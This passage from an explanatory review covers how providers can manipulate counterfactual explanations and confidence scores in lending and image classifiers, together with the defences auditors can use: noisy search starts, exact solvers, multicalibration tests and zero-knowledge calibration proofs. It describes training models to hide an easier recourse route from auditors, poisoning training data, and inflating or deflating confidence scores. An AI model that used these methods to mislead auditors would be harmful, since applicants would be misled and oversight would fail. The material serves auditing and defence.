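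The averages cover refused members of the favoured group. The prediction error term keeps the model accurate at its ordinary task. The next term pushes the approval probability at x + δ towards 1, so a search from there starts at or near an approved case. The distance term keeps δ small, because an approved case far from the applicant would require large changes to reach.

In the second stage, δ stays fixed and only the weights change. Write C(protected) and C(favoured) for the groups' average recourse costs when the search starts from real data, and C(favoured, δ) for the favoured group's average when the provider adds δ first. Training now minimises:

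prediction error + C(favoured, δ) + (C(protected) − C(favoured))²

The middle term keeps the change required by the secret route small. The squared term removes the difference between the groups that the auditor would measure, whichever group that difference favours. A side condition requires C(favoured, δ) to stay below C(protected). No term in the sum keeps the required changes small for people who do not get δ, so training can close the gap between the groups by making advice worse for both.

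The second stage is harder to compute. To adjust a weight, the training program has to calculate how a small change in that weight would affect each part of the sum. This is routine for the prediction error, but the costs depend on where the counterfactual search stops, and the search is a separate program that may take a thousand steps.

Slack and colleagues use implicit differentiation to avoid following those steps. At the point where the search stops, the quantity it minimises has a slope of zero. If a weight changes slightly, the stopping point moves to where the slope is zero again. How far it moves depends on how much the weight affects the slope there and how sharply the surface curves. For example, if a small increase in a weight raises the slope at a rate of 0.3 per unit and the curvature is 6, the stopping point moves in the opposite direction at a rate of 0.3/6 = 0.05 per unit.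 With many features the curvature becomes a matrix, but the reasoning is the same.

A provider can therefore train against an explanation program without knowing the program's search method, as long as the provider knows what the program minimises. If the program stops before it reaches a minimum, the calculation is only approximate. In the experiments, the first stage ran for 10,000 steps and the second for 15.

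### How much cheaper the secret route was

The experiments used two datasets. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States by 99 features. The models predicted whether a place had a high level of violent crime, and majority-Black communities were the protected group. For German Credit, the models predicted credit risk, women were the protected group, and the searches could change seven numerical features.

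Slack and colleagues trained a separate neural network against each of four search methods. The first was the method of Wachter and colleagues, and the second was a variant that favours changing fewer features. The third uses prototypes to pull its counterfactuals towards typical approved cases. The fourth, DiCE, produces several different counterfactuals, and Slack and colleagues used the closest. The methods measure distance differently, so the costs are best compared within a row.

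| Data and search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, favoured group | Cost, favoured group with δ | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Communities, sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Communities, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| Communities, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |
| German Credit, Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8 times |
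| German Credit, sparse Wachter | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0 times |
| German Credit, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2 times |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |

An auditor who used Wachter's method on the first model would see that the two groups need changes of similar size, 35.68 and 35.31, and find no discrimination. When δ is added, the favoured group needs a change of only 1.76. Slack and colleagues think the attack worked best here because Wachter's method minimises a simple sum, and because 99 features give the training more freedom than seven do. They also tried DiCE on a census dataset of 33,000 people, where δ roughly halved the change needed.

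Some of the German Credit numbers are inconsistent. For prototypes, the paper reports a gap of 0.06 between the groups, but the printed averages differ by 3.47 and imply a threefold reduction. Both reported figures would fit if the favoured group's average were about 10.5, so the printed average of 13.98 is probably a misprint.

The manipulation had little effect on accuracy. On Communities and Crime, ordinary training gave 81.2% and the manipulated models scored between 77.9% and 81.1%. On German Credit, ordinary training gave 71.1% and the manipulated models scored between 69.0% and 72.0%. An auditor checking accuracy would have little reason for suspicion. Checking for unrealistic advice would not help much either, because the counterfactuals found with δ were more realistic than those from ordinary models.

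The manipulated model made the two groups' costs about equal by raising both. With Wachter's method on Communities and Crime, the ordinary model gave average costs of 22.70 for the protected group and 19.11 for the other, while the manipulated model gave about 35 for each. Even members of the favoured group therefore got worse advice unless the provider added δ to their data. With the ordinary model, adding δ did not help, and the favoured group's average cost rose from 19.11 to 21.39.

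An auditor could train an ordinary model on the same data and look for such a rise, but it did not appear in every case. With prototypes, the protected group's cost barely changed, and with DiCE on German Credit, both groups' costs were far lower in the manipulated model.

The paper doesn't report the cost for the protected group with δ. Adding δ may help women as much as men, and the discrimination may lie only in the provider's choice of whose data to adjust. If the model ignores group membership, there are no incoherent pairs to find. The evidence is in the program that adds δ before the search, which an auditor with access to the code can read, and in the letters. Two people with identical applications for a 36-month loan would get different advice, 38 months for one and 24 for the other. Popoola and Sheppard's proposed comparison of explanations would catch this if it used letters the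 provider had sent. An auditor who generates their own explanations from the model would see only the equal costs.

### Changing where and how the search runs

Auditors can make the attack harder by starting the search from a different point. Slack and colleagues tried three other starting points for Wachter's method on the Communities and Crime dataset: the average approved case, a random case, and the applicant's data with random noise added.

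| Starting point | Cost, protected group | Cost, favoured group | Cost, favoured group with δ | Reported reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved case | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.50 | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| Random case | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| Applicant's data with noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Noise almost removed the advantage. It typically moves each feature by most of a standard deviation, whereas δ adds up to less than one standard deviation across all 99 features, so it makes little difference whether the provider added δ first. With noise, people without δ were also advised to make smaller changes than under the other starting points.

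The accuracy differs between rows because the provider trained a new manipulated model against each kind of search, and the one trained against the noisy search lost about six percentage points. Slack and colleagues describe this loss as a drawback of the defence, but the starting point of a search cannot affect the accuracy of a finished model, so an honest provider would lose nothing. The drop helps auditors, because a provider that still tries to cheat ends up with a noticeably worse model.

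The result is less clear on German Credit. Slack and colleagues call noise consistently the most effective option, but their figures show that random starting points left a smaller advantage than noise for all three methods they compared. With noise, the advantage was still 1.3 to 1.4 times. Developers also add noise for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The search in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which explains decisions about networks of linked items, starts with a little noise to avoid getting stuck close to the original case, though some searches still fail to flip the decision.

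Two other defences limit what the provider can shape. When Slack and colleagues let the search change fewer features, going from 99 to 59 in steps of ten, the manipulation stopped producing recourse that required only small changes, and accuracy barely fell. The auditor should choose the searchable features, however, because a provider could leave out the revealing ones. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters also substantially reduced the manipulation's advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. An honest provider would lose accuracy too, because it would have to use the smaller model for its decisions.

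All of these tests assume that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that public bodies often publish their test procedures, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. An auditor could keep the method secret, but people judged by a test have a reasonable claim to know what it is. Slack and colleagues left open whether a model trained against one method also fools another. If it usually does not, an auditor could publish a list of methods and choose among them at random, which would force the provider to train against all of them. The assumption is much easier to accept when the provider issues the explanations itself, because then it picks the method.

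### Poisoning the training data

An outsider who cannot choose the provider's loss function may still be able to add records to its training data. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies how such records can make recourse harder. The attacker can submit cases and see the decisions, and has a program that generates counterfactuals, but doesn't need to see inside the model.

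The simplest case is a classifier that gives each applicant the same decision as the most similar past applicant. Suppose a past applicant with an income of €27,000 was refused and the next one up, with €31,000, was approved. The boundary lies halfway, at €29,000, so the refused applicant needs €2,000 more. If someone adds a record of a refusal at €29,000, the boundary moves to €30,000 and the applicant needs €3,000 more. Artelt and colleagues prove that adding such a record on the boundary always increases the change the targeted person must make to be approved by this kind of classifier. They prove a similar result for everyone refused by a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. In this case the poisoned records go into the gap, and the proof requires training data that can be separated perfectly.

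The general algorithm extends the same idea to other models. The attacker collects refused cases from the targeted group and measures how far each is from approval. The attacker then repeatedly picks cases, favoring those close to the decision boundary, and finds three different counterfactuals for each. New records are created in the direction of these counterfactuals, some of them past the boundary, and all are labeled as refusals. A model trained on the enlarged dataset learns to refuse people in that area, so people need to make larger changes to be approved.

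The attacker's choice of cases determines whether the attack targets one person, a group, or everyone who is refused. Artelt and colleagues tested all three on German Credit, Communities and Crime, and records of diabetes patients. They used neural networks, random forests and linear support vector machines, with four ways of finding counterfactuals: DiCE, prototypes, the nearest training case with the desired result, and FACE, which looks for a path to approval through realistic cases. The table gives the median increase in cost for the neural networks when the attack targeted everyone.

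| Method of finding counterfactuals | Amount of poisoning | German Credit | Diabetes | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training case | 10% | 1.06 | 0.68 | 5.18 |
| DiCE | 10% | 1.93 | 0.66 | 6.65 |
| Prototypes | 20% | 0.38 | 1.24 | 9.04 |
| FACE | 40% | 2.36 | 1.60 | 11.81 |

Across all three kinds of model, the cost rose in 33 of 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved FACE. The attacker always used DiCE to build the poisoned records, but they affected the other methods too. In Slack and colleagues' attack, the provider has to train the model against a particular search, whereas poisoned data move the decision boundary itself, so every search has to go further.

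Targeting a group was harder. The difference in cost between the protected groups grew in 35 of 36 combinations, but often only slightly, and most methods required 40% or 50% poisoning. Artelt and colleagues say this is because records that harm one group also affect similar people in the other. They tested attacks on individuals only for neural networks on the diabetes data, because each person required a new attack and a newly trained model. These attacks also raised the cost.

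They call the required amounts relatively small, but ten percent is a lot for an outsider attacking a bank. A bank usually learns from its own borrowers' repayment records, so the attacker would have to take out loans under many identities and default on them. The attack is more plausible where a provider buys data, collects it from the public, or pools it with other firms, or where the attacker works for the provider. Accuracy also falls as the share of poisoned data rises, most of all in attacks that target everyone, so a provider that tests new models on older, trusted records might notice.

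Ordinary data cleaning did much worse. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard tests for unusual records. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after few splits. Local Outlier Factor flags records in much sparser surroundings than their neighbours. The records flagged were often poisoned, but both tests missed most of the poisoned records. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, flagging a tenth of the records at random will find about a tenth of the poisoned ones. Both tests found a smaller share than such guessing would.

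These tests have trouble finding the poisoned records because they look for unusual features, and only the labels are wrong. The algorithm creates each record close to a real applicant near the decision boundary, so its income, age and savings look normal. A test that compared each label with those of similar applicants would suit this attack better, but real data also contain many people near the boundary whose results differ from their neighbours', and deleting them all would distort the model in another way.

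In *Who Dunit?*, Artelt (2024) suggests starting from the explanation instead. An investigator would trace a suspicious counterfactual back to the training records that influenced it most, and could then check where they came from. If a counterfactual that required €10,000 more income depended mainly on forty refusals that one data supplier had delivered in the same week, that would be a strong lead. Auditors with only black-box access can't use this method because it requires the training data.

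### Searches with guarantees

Slack and colleagues ended by calling for explanations with optimality guarantees, which are proofs that no closer counterfactual exists. Such methods already existed for some models. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) turned the search in a neural network into a mixed-integer program, a system of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can rule out entire regions of the search space at once and so prove that no closer counterfactual remains. The running times were comparable to those of gradient-based methods.

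An exact search removes the advantage of adding δ. In the loan example, it would find the 38-month term whether it started from 36 months or 36.5, so the provider could not reserve a smaller change for the applicants it favours. An auditor could also use it to check whether women and men really need equally small changes to get a different decision from the model.

Exact search has become fast for tree ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees and are common in credit scoring. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that uses the limited number of thresholds with which trees compare each feature. Trees treat two incomes between the same neighbouring thresholds identically, so the solver has to consider only a finite number of intervals. For one common type of forest with 100 trees, the median time to a proven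 optimum was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds on ten datasets. Requiring realistic counterfactuals raised this to between 9 and 43 seconds, which is still quick enough for a lender to run the search for every refusal.

Khouna and colleagues also report that approximate searches for tree ensembles regularly return changes larger than the smallest sufficient one, sometimes more than ten times as large, and that the errors can affect people unevenly. Advice that requires large changes is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, even if it requires larger changes from one group than another. But because of these errors, a provider with an exact method available has little excuse for issuing approximate explanations.

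Neural networks remain harder to check exactly. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared a method based on formal proofs with three approximate ones on 21 datasets. Wachter's method changed about 20 features on average where about two were enough, and in around a tenth of cases it found no valid counterfactual for the networks. DiCE came much closer to the formal method. However, these networks had between 273 and 1,121 parameters, and the manipulated networks for Communities and Crime, with four layers of 200 nodes, had roughly 140,000. The formal method also relied on a standard encoding for networks whose units respond in straight-line segments. That encoding doesn't cover the units Slack and colleagues used, which respond in a smooth curve. A provider that wanted to avoid exact checks could choose a large network of this kind, and an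 auditor could reasonably ask why it needed one.

Guarantees also differ in what they cover. Ignatiev and colleagues' main method proves that the decision will flip if the recipient makes the stated changes and keeps certain other features fixed, whatever happens to the rest. It also proves that no smaller subset of those changes would be enough. Because the method does not measure distance, it cannot show that €2,000 would have worked when the letter specifies €9,000. The researchers also tried listing every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features. For tree ensembles, the program did not finish within five minutes in 428 of 3,755 cases. In the rest, the median number of such counterfactuals was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. A provider can therefore prove that its explanation changes as few features as possible and still have had many such explanations to choose from.

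According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), much of the recent work on robust counterfactuals aims mainly to keep an explanation valid when the provider retrains the model or the data change slightly. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) describes a search that alternates between proposing a counterfactual and looking for a small error that would undo it. For the points-based lender, a search that allowed for income errors of up to €1,000 would recommend raising income by €3,000 instead of €2,000. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) notes that counterfactuals with higher approval probabilities tend to survive changes better. This robustness helps recipients, but it asks more of them and does not prevent a provider from hiding an easier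 route. It also gives a dishonest provider a respectable reason for recommending large changes.

So for tree ensembles and small neural networks, exact search closes the gap that Slack and colleagues found, if the auditor can inspect the model. An auditor with black-box access can only run more searches from different starting points. Finding a closer counterfactual proves that the provider's explanation was not the closest, but failing to find one does not prove that it was.

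Exact search does not help against poisoned data. The smaller change that would have reversed the decision no longer does so in the poisoned model, so even a perfect search will correctly report that a larger change is needed. To detect the damage, someone has to compare the model with one trained without the suspect records.

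## Inflating the confidence score reported with a decision

Even if an explanation is valid and names the smallest sufficient change, it may misstate the model's confidence in the decision. For example, a lender might write "refused, with 95% confidence" when its model gave 65%. An auditor who only counts wrong decisions will miss this, because inflating the number doesn't change any decision. But a bank employee who sees the inflated number has less reason to review the case.

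### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. A lender is right about an approval if the borrower repays, and right about a refusal if the applicant would have defaulted. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), an auditor sorts N decisions into bins by stated confidence and adds up the gaps:

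ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of decisions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that were right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. If a lender states 95% for 100 decisions and 80 of them are right, the error is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. If it also makes 300 decisions at 70% confidence and gets 210 right, that bin has no gap, and the overall error falls to 100/400 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

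A low calibration error does not prove that the lender reported each confidence score truthfully. Suppose a model is correctly 95% sure of half its decisions and 65% sure of the rest, and the lender reports 80% for all. Since 80% of the decisions are right, the calibration error is zero, but half the recipients got a score 15 points too high. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on all the calibration measures known before it, reporting the average for every decision does at least as well as reporting the true confidence for each.

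*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains that a provider can also make its past forecasts look calibrated by misreporting later ones. For example, a forecaster gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, and 54 come up heads. If it then gives a 50% chance to eight events that it knows will not happen, its record at 50% becomes 54 out of 108, a perfect calibration score.

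### Attacks through the input

An outsider who cannot edit the reported score may still be able to change the case the system receives. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied this with image classifiers in *Calibration Attacks*. Their program makes tiny changes to an image and keeps a change only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction without altering the predicted label. The table gives the calibration error for one type of network, ResNet-50, on three image datasets.

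| Attack | Effect on confidence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it | 0.540 | 0.361 | 0.396 |
| Random | Moves it towards a random value | 0.558 | 0.344 | 0.399 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Raises it for wrong answers, lowers it for right ones | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |

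With black-box access, the attacker needs to see the confidence scores as well as the labels. On CIFAR-100, lowering confidence took a median of about 43 queries. A second version of the attacks uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs its architecture and weights. The maximum-miscalibration attack also requires the true answers. For models that answer questions about images, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a way to do without the true answers. The attacker treats confident answers as right and unconfident ones as wrong. In every test of this method, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

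Raising confidence harmed calibration much less than lowering it did, because an accurate model's confidence can't exceed its accuracy by much. If a share a of the answers is right and the system always reports 100% confidence, the calibration error is 1 − a. The CIFAR-100 model was right 88.1% of the time, which gives an error of about 0.12, close to the measured 0.124. The maximum-miscalibration attack can cause a much larger error, up to 1 − a/K for K possible answers, or 0.6 for a yes-or-no decision with 80% accuracy.

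Inflating confidence can even make a model look better calibrated. A second type of network had an average confidence of 88.2% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 93.5%, so raising its confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.064 to 0.043. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack that raised confidence cut the error of a classifier trained to resist attacks from 9.03% to 0.91%, presumably because that training had left it underconfident. The same method increased the error of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 3.70% to 23.72%.

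Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, extended the attacks to networks of linked items, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. A fraudster could pay trusted accounts to raise the system's confidence that the fraudster's own account is legitimate. The overconfidence attack increased the calibration error in only 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, and reduced it in six, although Dang and colleagues call it consistently effective. Under the definition of ECE above, inflation does less harm to more accurate models, since a model that is always right and always certain has an error of zero. Dang and colleagues derive a formula that implies the opposite.

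Other attacks damage accuracy and confidence together. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) planted false evidence in the pages that models read, and their accuracy was 36.6% while their average confidence was 76%. An ordinary accuracy check would expose this attack.

### Detecting and resisting altered inputs

Obadinma and colleagues tried three standard detectors of altered images. One of them, SpectralDefense, separated clean images almost perfectly from those altered to change the label. Against the black-box overconfidence attack, it scored between 50.4 and 52.3 on the three datasets, and guessing would score 50. When the attacker had used the model's gradients, it scored between 93.7 and 99.0.

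The defences were tested against the maximum-miscalibration attack. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | Error before attack | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

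Obadinma and colleagues devised compression scaling, which had the lowest error after the attack in five of six comparisons. It raises low scores, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. It therefore does not help against inflation, and a provider that applied it to a weak model would itself be inflating scores.

Emde and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how bad a model's calibration could become when its inputs are changed by up to a given amount. A lender could use this limit to judge how much outsiders could worsen its model's calibration by altering inputs. The limit does not cover cases where the provider edits the score after the model has produced it.

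### Rewriting the score

A provider can rescale the output without changing the applicant's data. Temperature scaling, the first defence in the table, is a standard correction for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. *GateDrain* (2026) calculated that one image-recognition system used a T of about 2.13, which cut its calibration error from 14.757% to 2.296% without changing any top label.

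A provider can use the same formula to inflate confidence by choosing a small T. For a yes-or-no decision, T = 0.5 squares the odds, so a confidence of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1). A confidence of 65% becomes about 78%, and 50% stays at 50%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that this rescaling cannot change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5. A lender with a different threshold can keep its decisions the same by making them first and rescaling only the number in the letter.

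Detectors of altered inputs do not help here because the provider has not altered the inputs. An auditor who can run the model can recompute the score and compare it with the one in the decision letter. This reveals whether the provider changed the score after the model produced it, but not whether the provider trained the model to give false scores. To detect that, the auditor has to compare the model's scores with actual outcomes.

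### Confidential Guardian

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) considers a provider that lowers confidence instead of raising it. Many systems pass uncertain cases to a person. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants can make its model uncertain about them, then send them through a slow review with burdensome requirements. Regulators see few outright refusals, and the lender can justify the extra review as caution.

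In an attack called Mirage, the provider trains the model normally on most people but sets a different target for a chosen group. For that group, the correct answer should get a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of possible answers, and the other answers should share the rest equally. With two possible answers and ε = 0.2, the target is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%. The model still gives the correct answer the highest probability, so it stays accurate, but a rule that sends decisions with confidence below 70% to manual review will send the whole group there.

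An auditor can detect manipulated confidence scores by measuring the model's calibration on a reference dataset with known outcomes. If the model is right about 94% of the targeted people but reports 60% confidence, the gap will show. But the provider may refuse to hand over its model, and an auditor who relies on the provider's own calculations has to trust them.

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem. It lets one party convince another that hidden information has some property, without revealing anything else about it. For example, someone can prove to a doubtful colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who could not see a difference would guess right half the time, and would answer correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After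 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still does not know which is red.

In Confidential Guardian, the hidden information is the model, and the property is that its calibration error stays within a public limit, α. The procedure has these steps:

1. The provider commits to a model, which works like putting it in a sealed envelope. The provider cannot change it later without the auditor noticing.
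2. For each case in the reference dataset, the provider proves that the confidence score came from the committed model.
3. The two parties' programs sort the cases into bins and keep hidden totals of the number of cases, the confidence and the correct answers.
4. The provider proves whether the gap in every bin is within α. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The auditor can supply the reference dataset, which stops the provider from choosing easy cases. It would be safest to reveal the cases only after the provider has committed to its model.

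Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on several datasets. In the credit data, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. They targeted married people in professional jobs in the census data, white men in the face data, and pictures of willows in CIFAR-100.

| Data | Share targeted | Accuracy before and after | Overall error before and after | Gap in the targeted bin | Time per case |
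|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.16% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
| Census | 8.39% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| Faces | 22.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 s |

Accuracy barely changed, but the gap in the targeted bin was easy to see. At the measured speed, a laptop would take about an hour to process the 9,000 credit cases and would exchange 25 gigabytes of data. The 4,741 faces would take 18 days and require exchanging six terabytes, so larger models need more computers or smaller reference datasets.

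A weaker attack is harder to detect. With ε = 0.8 on the credit data, the gap in the targeted bin fell from 0.114 to 0.042. But the target confidence was then 90%, which gives the lender a poor excuse for a manual review.

The attack can be harder to detect than the overall errors suggest. Changing one score affects at most two bins, so changing 1% of scores cannot move the overall error by more than 0.02. In the willow experiment it rose by 0.116, so the retraining must have changed the scores of many other images too. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can avoid such side effects by adding artificial neurons that alter scores only within a chosen region. This method is cumbersome in practice, but it would change the overall error less.

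A pass also applies only to the committed model. A provider could submit a model that doesn't inflate confidence scores to the audit and use another to produce the scores in its letters, unless it also proves that each score came from the committed model.

### Whether the same check catches inflation

The proof also applies to inflated scores, since ECE counts gaps in both directions. But inflated cases are harder to detect because they usually join a bin that already holds many cases. Suppose a well-calibrated lender makes 1,000 decisions, most with high confidence, and then changes the scores of 20.

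| | Lowered from 95% to 65% | Raised from 65% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cases already in the new bin | 30 | 800 |
| Gap in the new bin | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Overall error | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Few honestly reported cases have a confidence of 65%, so adding 20 that are right 95% of the time noticeably raises the accuracy in that bin. The average hardly changes when 20 cases that are right 65% of the time join 800 honestly reported at 95%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest allowing an overall error of 0.01 to 0.03. If the auditor allowed a gap of 0.03 in each bin, this lender could inflate the confidence of up to 88 cases and still pass.

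The overall calibration error is no better at detecting inflation limited to a few cases. If the system was well calibrated and the provider inflates the scores of 2% of its cases by 0.3, the error rises by at most 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, well within the tolerance. An auditor who examines those 2% separately would find a gap of 0.3 between reported confidence and accuracy.

### Checking groups and regions

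The auditor therefore has to measure calibration within groups, and the provider will not say which group it chose. Researchers call calibration across a large collection of groups multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines multicalibration error as the largest group error after weighting each group by its size. A group with a calibration gap of 0.3 that makes up 2% of cases would contribute only 0.006, so an auditor looking for tampering should use the unweighted gap. Searching every group also takes a lot of computation. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring the multicalibration error of an existing model can take more computation than training a model that keeps it low.

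*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) describes a way to check stated probabilities without a fixed list of groups. The auditor trains a second model to predict where those probabilities are wrong, sorts the cases by predicted error, and tests whether the real errors change along that order. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) recommends this test partly because a short list of groups can miss people who belong to several at once.

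*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides people into "pockets" according to the features that predict the outcome. It forms the pockets on one part of the data and tests them on another. An auditor needs the features, outcomes and predictions, but not access to the model.

They applied this to synthetic data based on an American algorithm that selects patients for extra care, having first converted the algorithm's scores into predicted numbers of chronic illnesses. The average prediction was 1.35 illnesses per patient, close to the true average of 1.36, because larger errors cancelled out. The predictions were 0.78 too low in one of five pockets, which contained a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the other four.

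In simulations with an error planted in one region, the method located the smaller errors better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It did badly when the region depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. This weakness matters for tampering because a provider may target people for reasons unrelated to whether they repay. Modenesi and colleagues also compare named groups within each region, which helps if the auditor has recorded the right attribute. They require at least 100 cases per group, so an auditor would need about 5,000 outcomes to test a group that makes up 2% of the total.

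### Honest miscalibration

A gap between confidence and accuracy is common even without tampering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), current AI models rated their confidence in their answers, and OpenAI's model gave about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. That gap of about 0.16 is slightly larger than the 0.15 in the lender example. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

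Small samples produce false alarms too. If a bin holds 50 cases and the lender's stated 65% is correct, chance alone will create a gap of more than 0.03 about two times in three. The method of calculation can also contribute to false alarms. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, found that apparent differences in calibration between groups disappeared after a correction to how tied scores were sorted into bins. The correction reduced every group's measured error by a factor of two to four.

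If a single temperature setting removes most of the gap between reported confidence and accuracy, the model is probably just overconfident, though the provider should explain why it didn't make such an easy correction. A gap that remains in one narrow group is more suspicious, but it could also come from too little training data about those people.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Every test of calibration depends on knowing which decisions were right, and a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. The bank could therefore have reported 95% confidence in every refusal,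 and no one could have disproved it from these records.

Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones. But *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) notes that the estimate has to extrapolate beyond those records because refused applicants have different characteristics. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites earlier research on consumer credit that found that the necessary assumptions hold only under narrow conditions. The analysis of the German bank goes further and concludes that the data do not determine the correction.

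A zero-knowledge proof cannot supply the missing outcomes. If the reference dataset contains only accepted borrowers, the provider can prove that its model is well calibrated for them and still exaggerate its confidence in refusals. The lender can address this most directly by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and recording who repays, although some will default. An auditor could also ask a credit agency whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only people whom another lender accepted, and the terms may have been different.

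## Wording and promises that overstate certainty

"Earn €2,000 more and you will be approved" is a promise about a future decision, unlike a confidence score, which describes a decision the lender has already made. The model may change before the applicant returns. Such a promise is easier to check than the confidence in a refusal, because an auditor only has to see whether the lender approves the changed application and doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid.

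### Promises with no margin

In the lender example, €2,000 more income raises the applicant's score to exactly 60, the minimum for approval, so any revision that works against the applicant, however small, breaks the promise. With €4,000 more, the applicant would have four points to spare.

| Revision by the lender | Score with €2,000 more | Score with €4,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, approval | 64, approval |
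| Minimum score rises to 61 | 60, refusal | 64, approval |
| Permanent contract adds 9 points, not 10 | 59, refusal | 63, approval |
| Each €1,000 of income adds 1.95 points, not 2 | 58.55, refusal | 62.45, approval |

The larger change still leads to approval under all three revisions, but it requires twice as much extra income from the applicant. A lender can honestly name the smaller change if it adds that the change leaves no margin. If the lender writes "will be approved" while expecting to update the model within the year, it overstates how certain approval is.

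### Failure after retraining

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues measured how often counterfactuals fail when the model has barely changed. For each of six datasets, they trained a neural network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 networks with one record missing from the training data and 100 with a different random seed, which determines a network's initial weights.

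The table shows Black and colleagues' results for three credit datasets. HELOC contains applications for home equity credit. The ordinary search looks for the smallest total change, and the stable search is a remedy they devised.

| Data and search | Failed after losing one record | Failed after a new seed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, ordinary | 41% | 56% | 1.33 |
| German Credit, stable | 0% | 7% | 3.40 |
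| Taiwanese credit cards, ordinary | 30% | 78% | 1.56 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, stable | 0% | 4% | 3.50 |
| HELOC, ordinary | 30% | 43% | 0.24 |
| HELOC, stable | 0% | 0% | 1.71 |

Changing the random seed, which has nothing to do with the applicant or the economy, invalidated between 43% and 78% of the ordinary counterfactuals. The highest failure rate in the study was 94%, for one search method on medical data about seizures.

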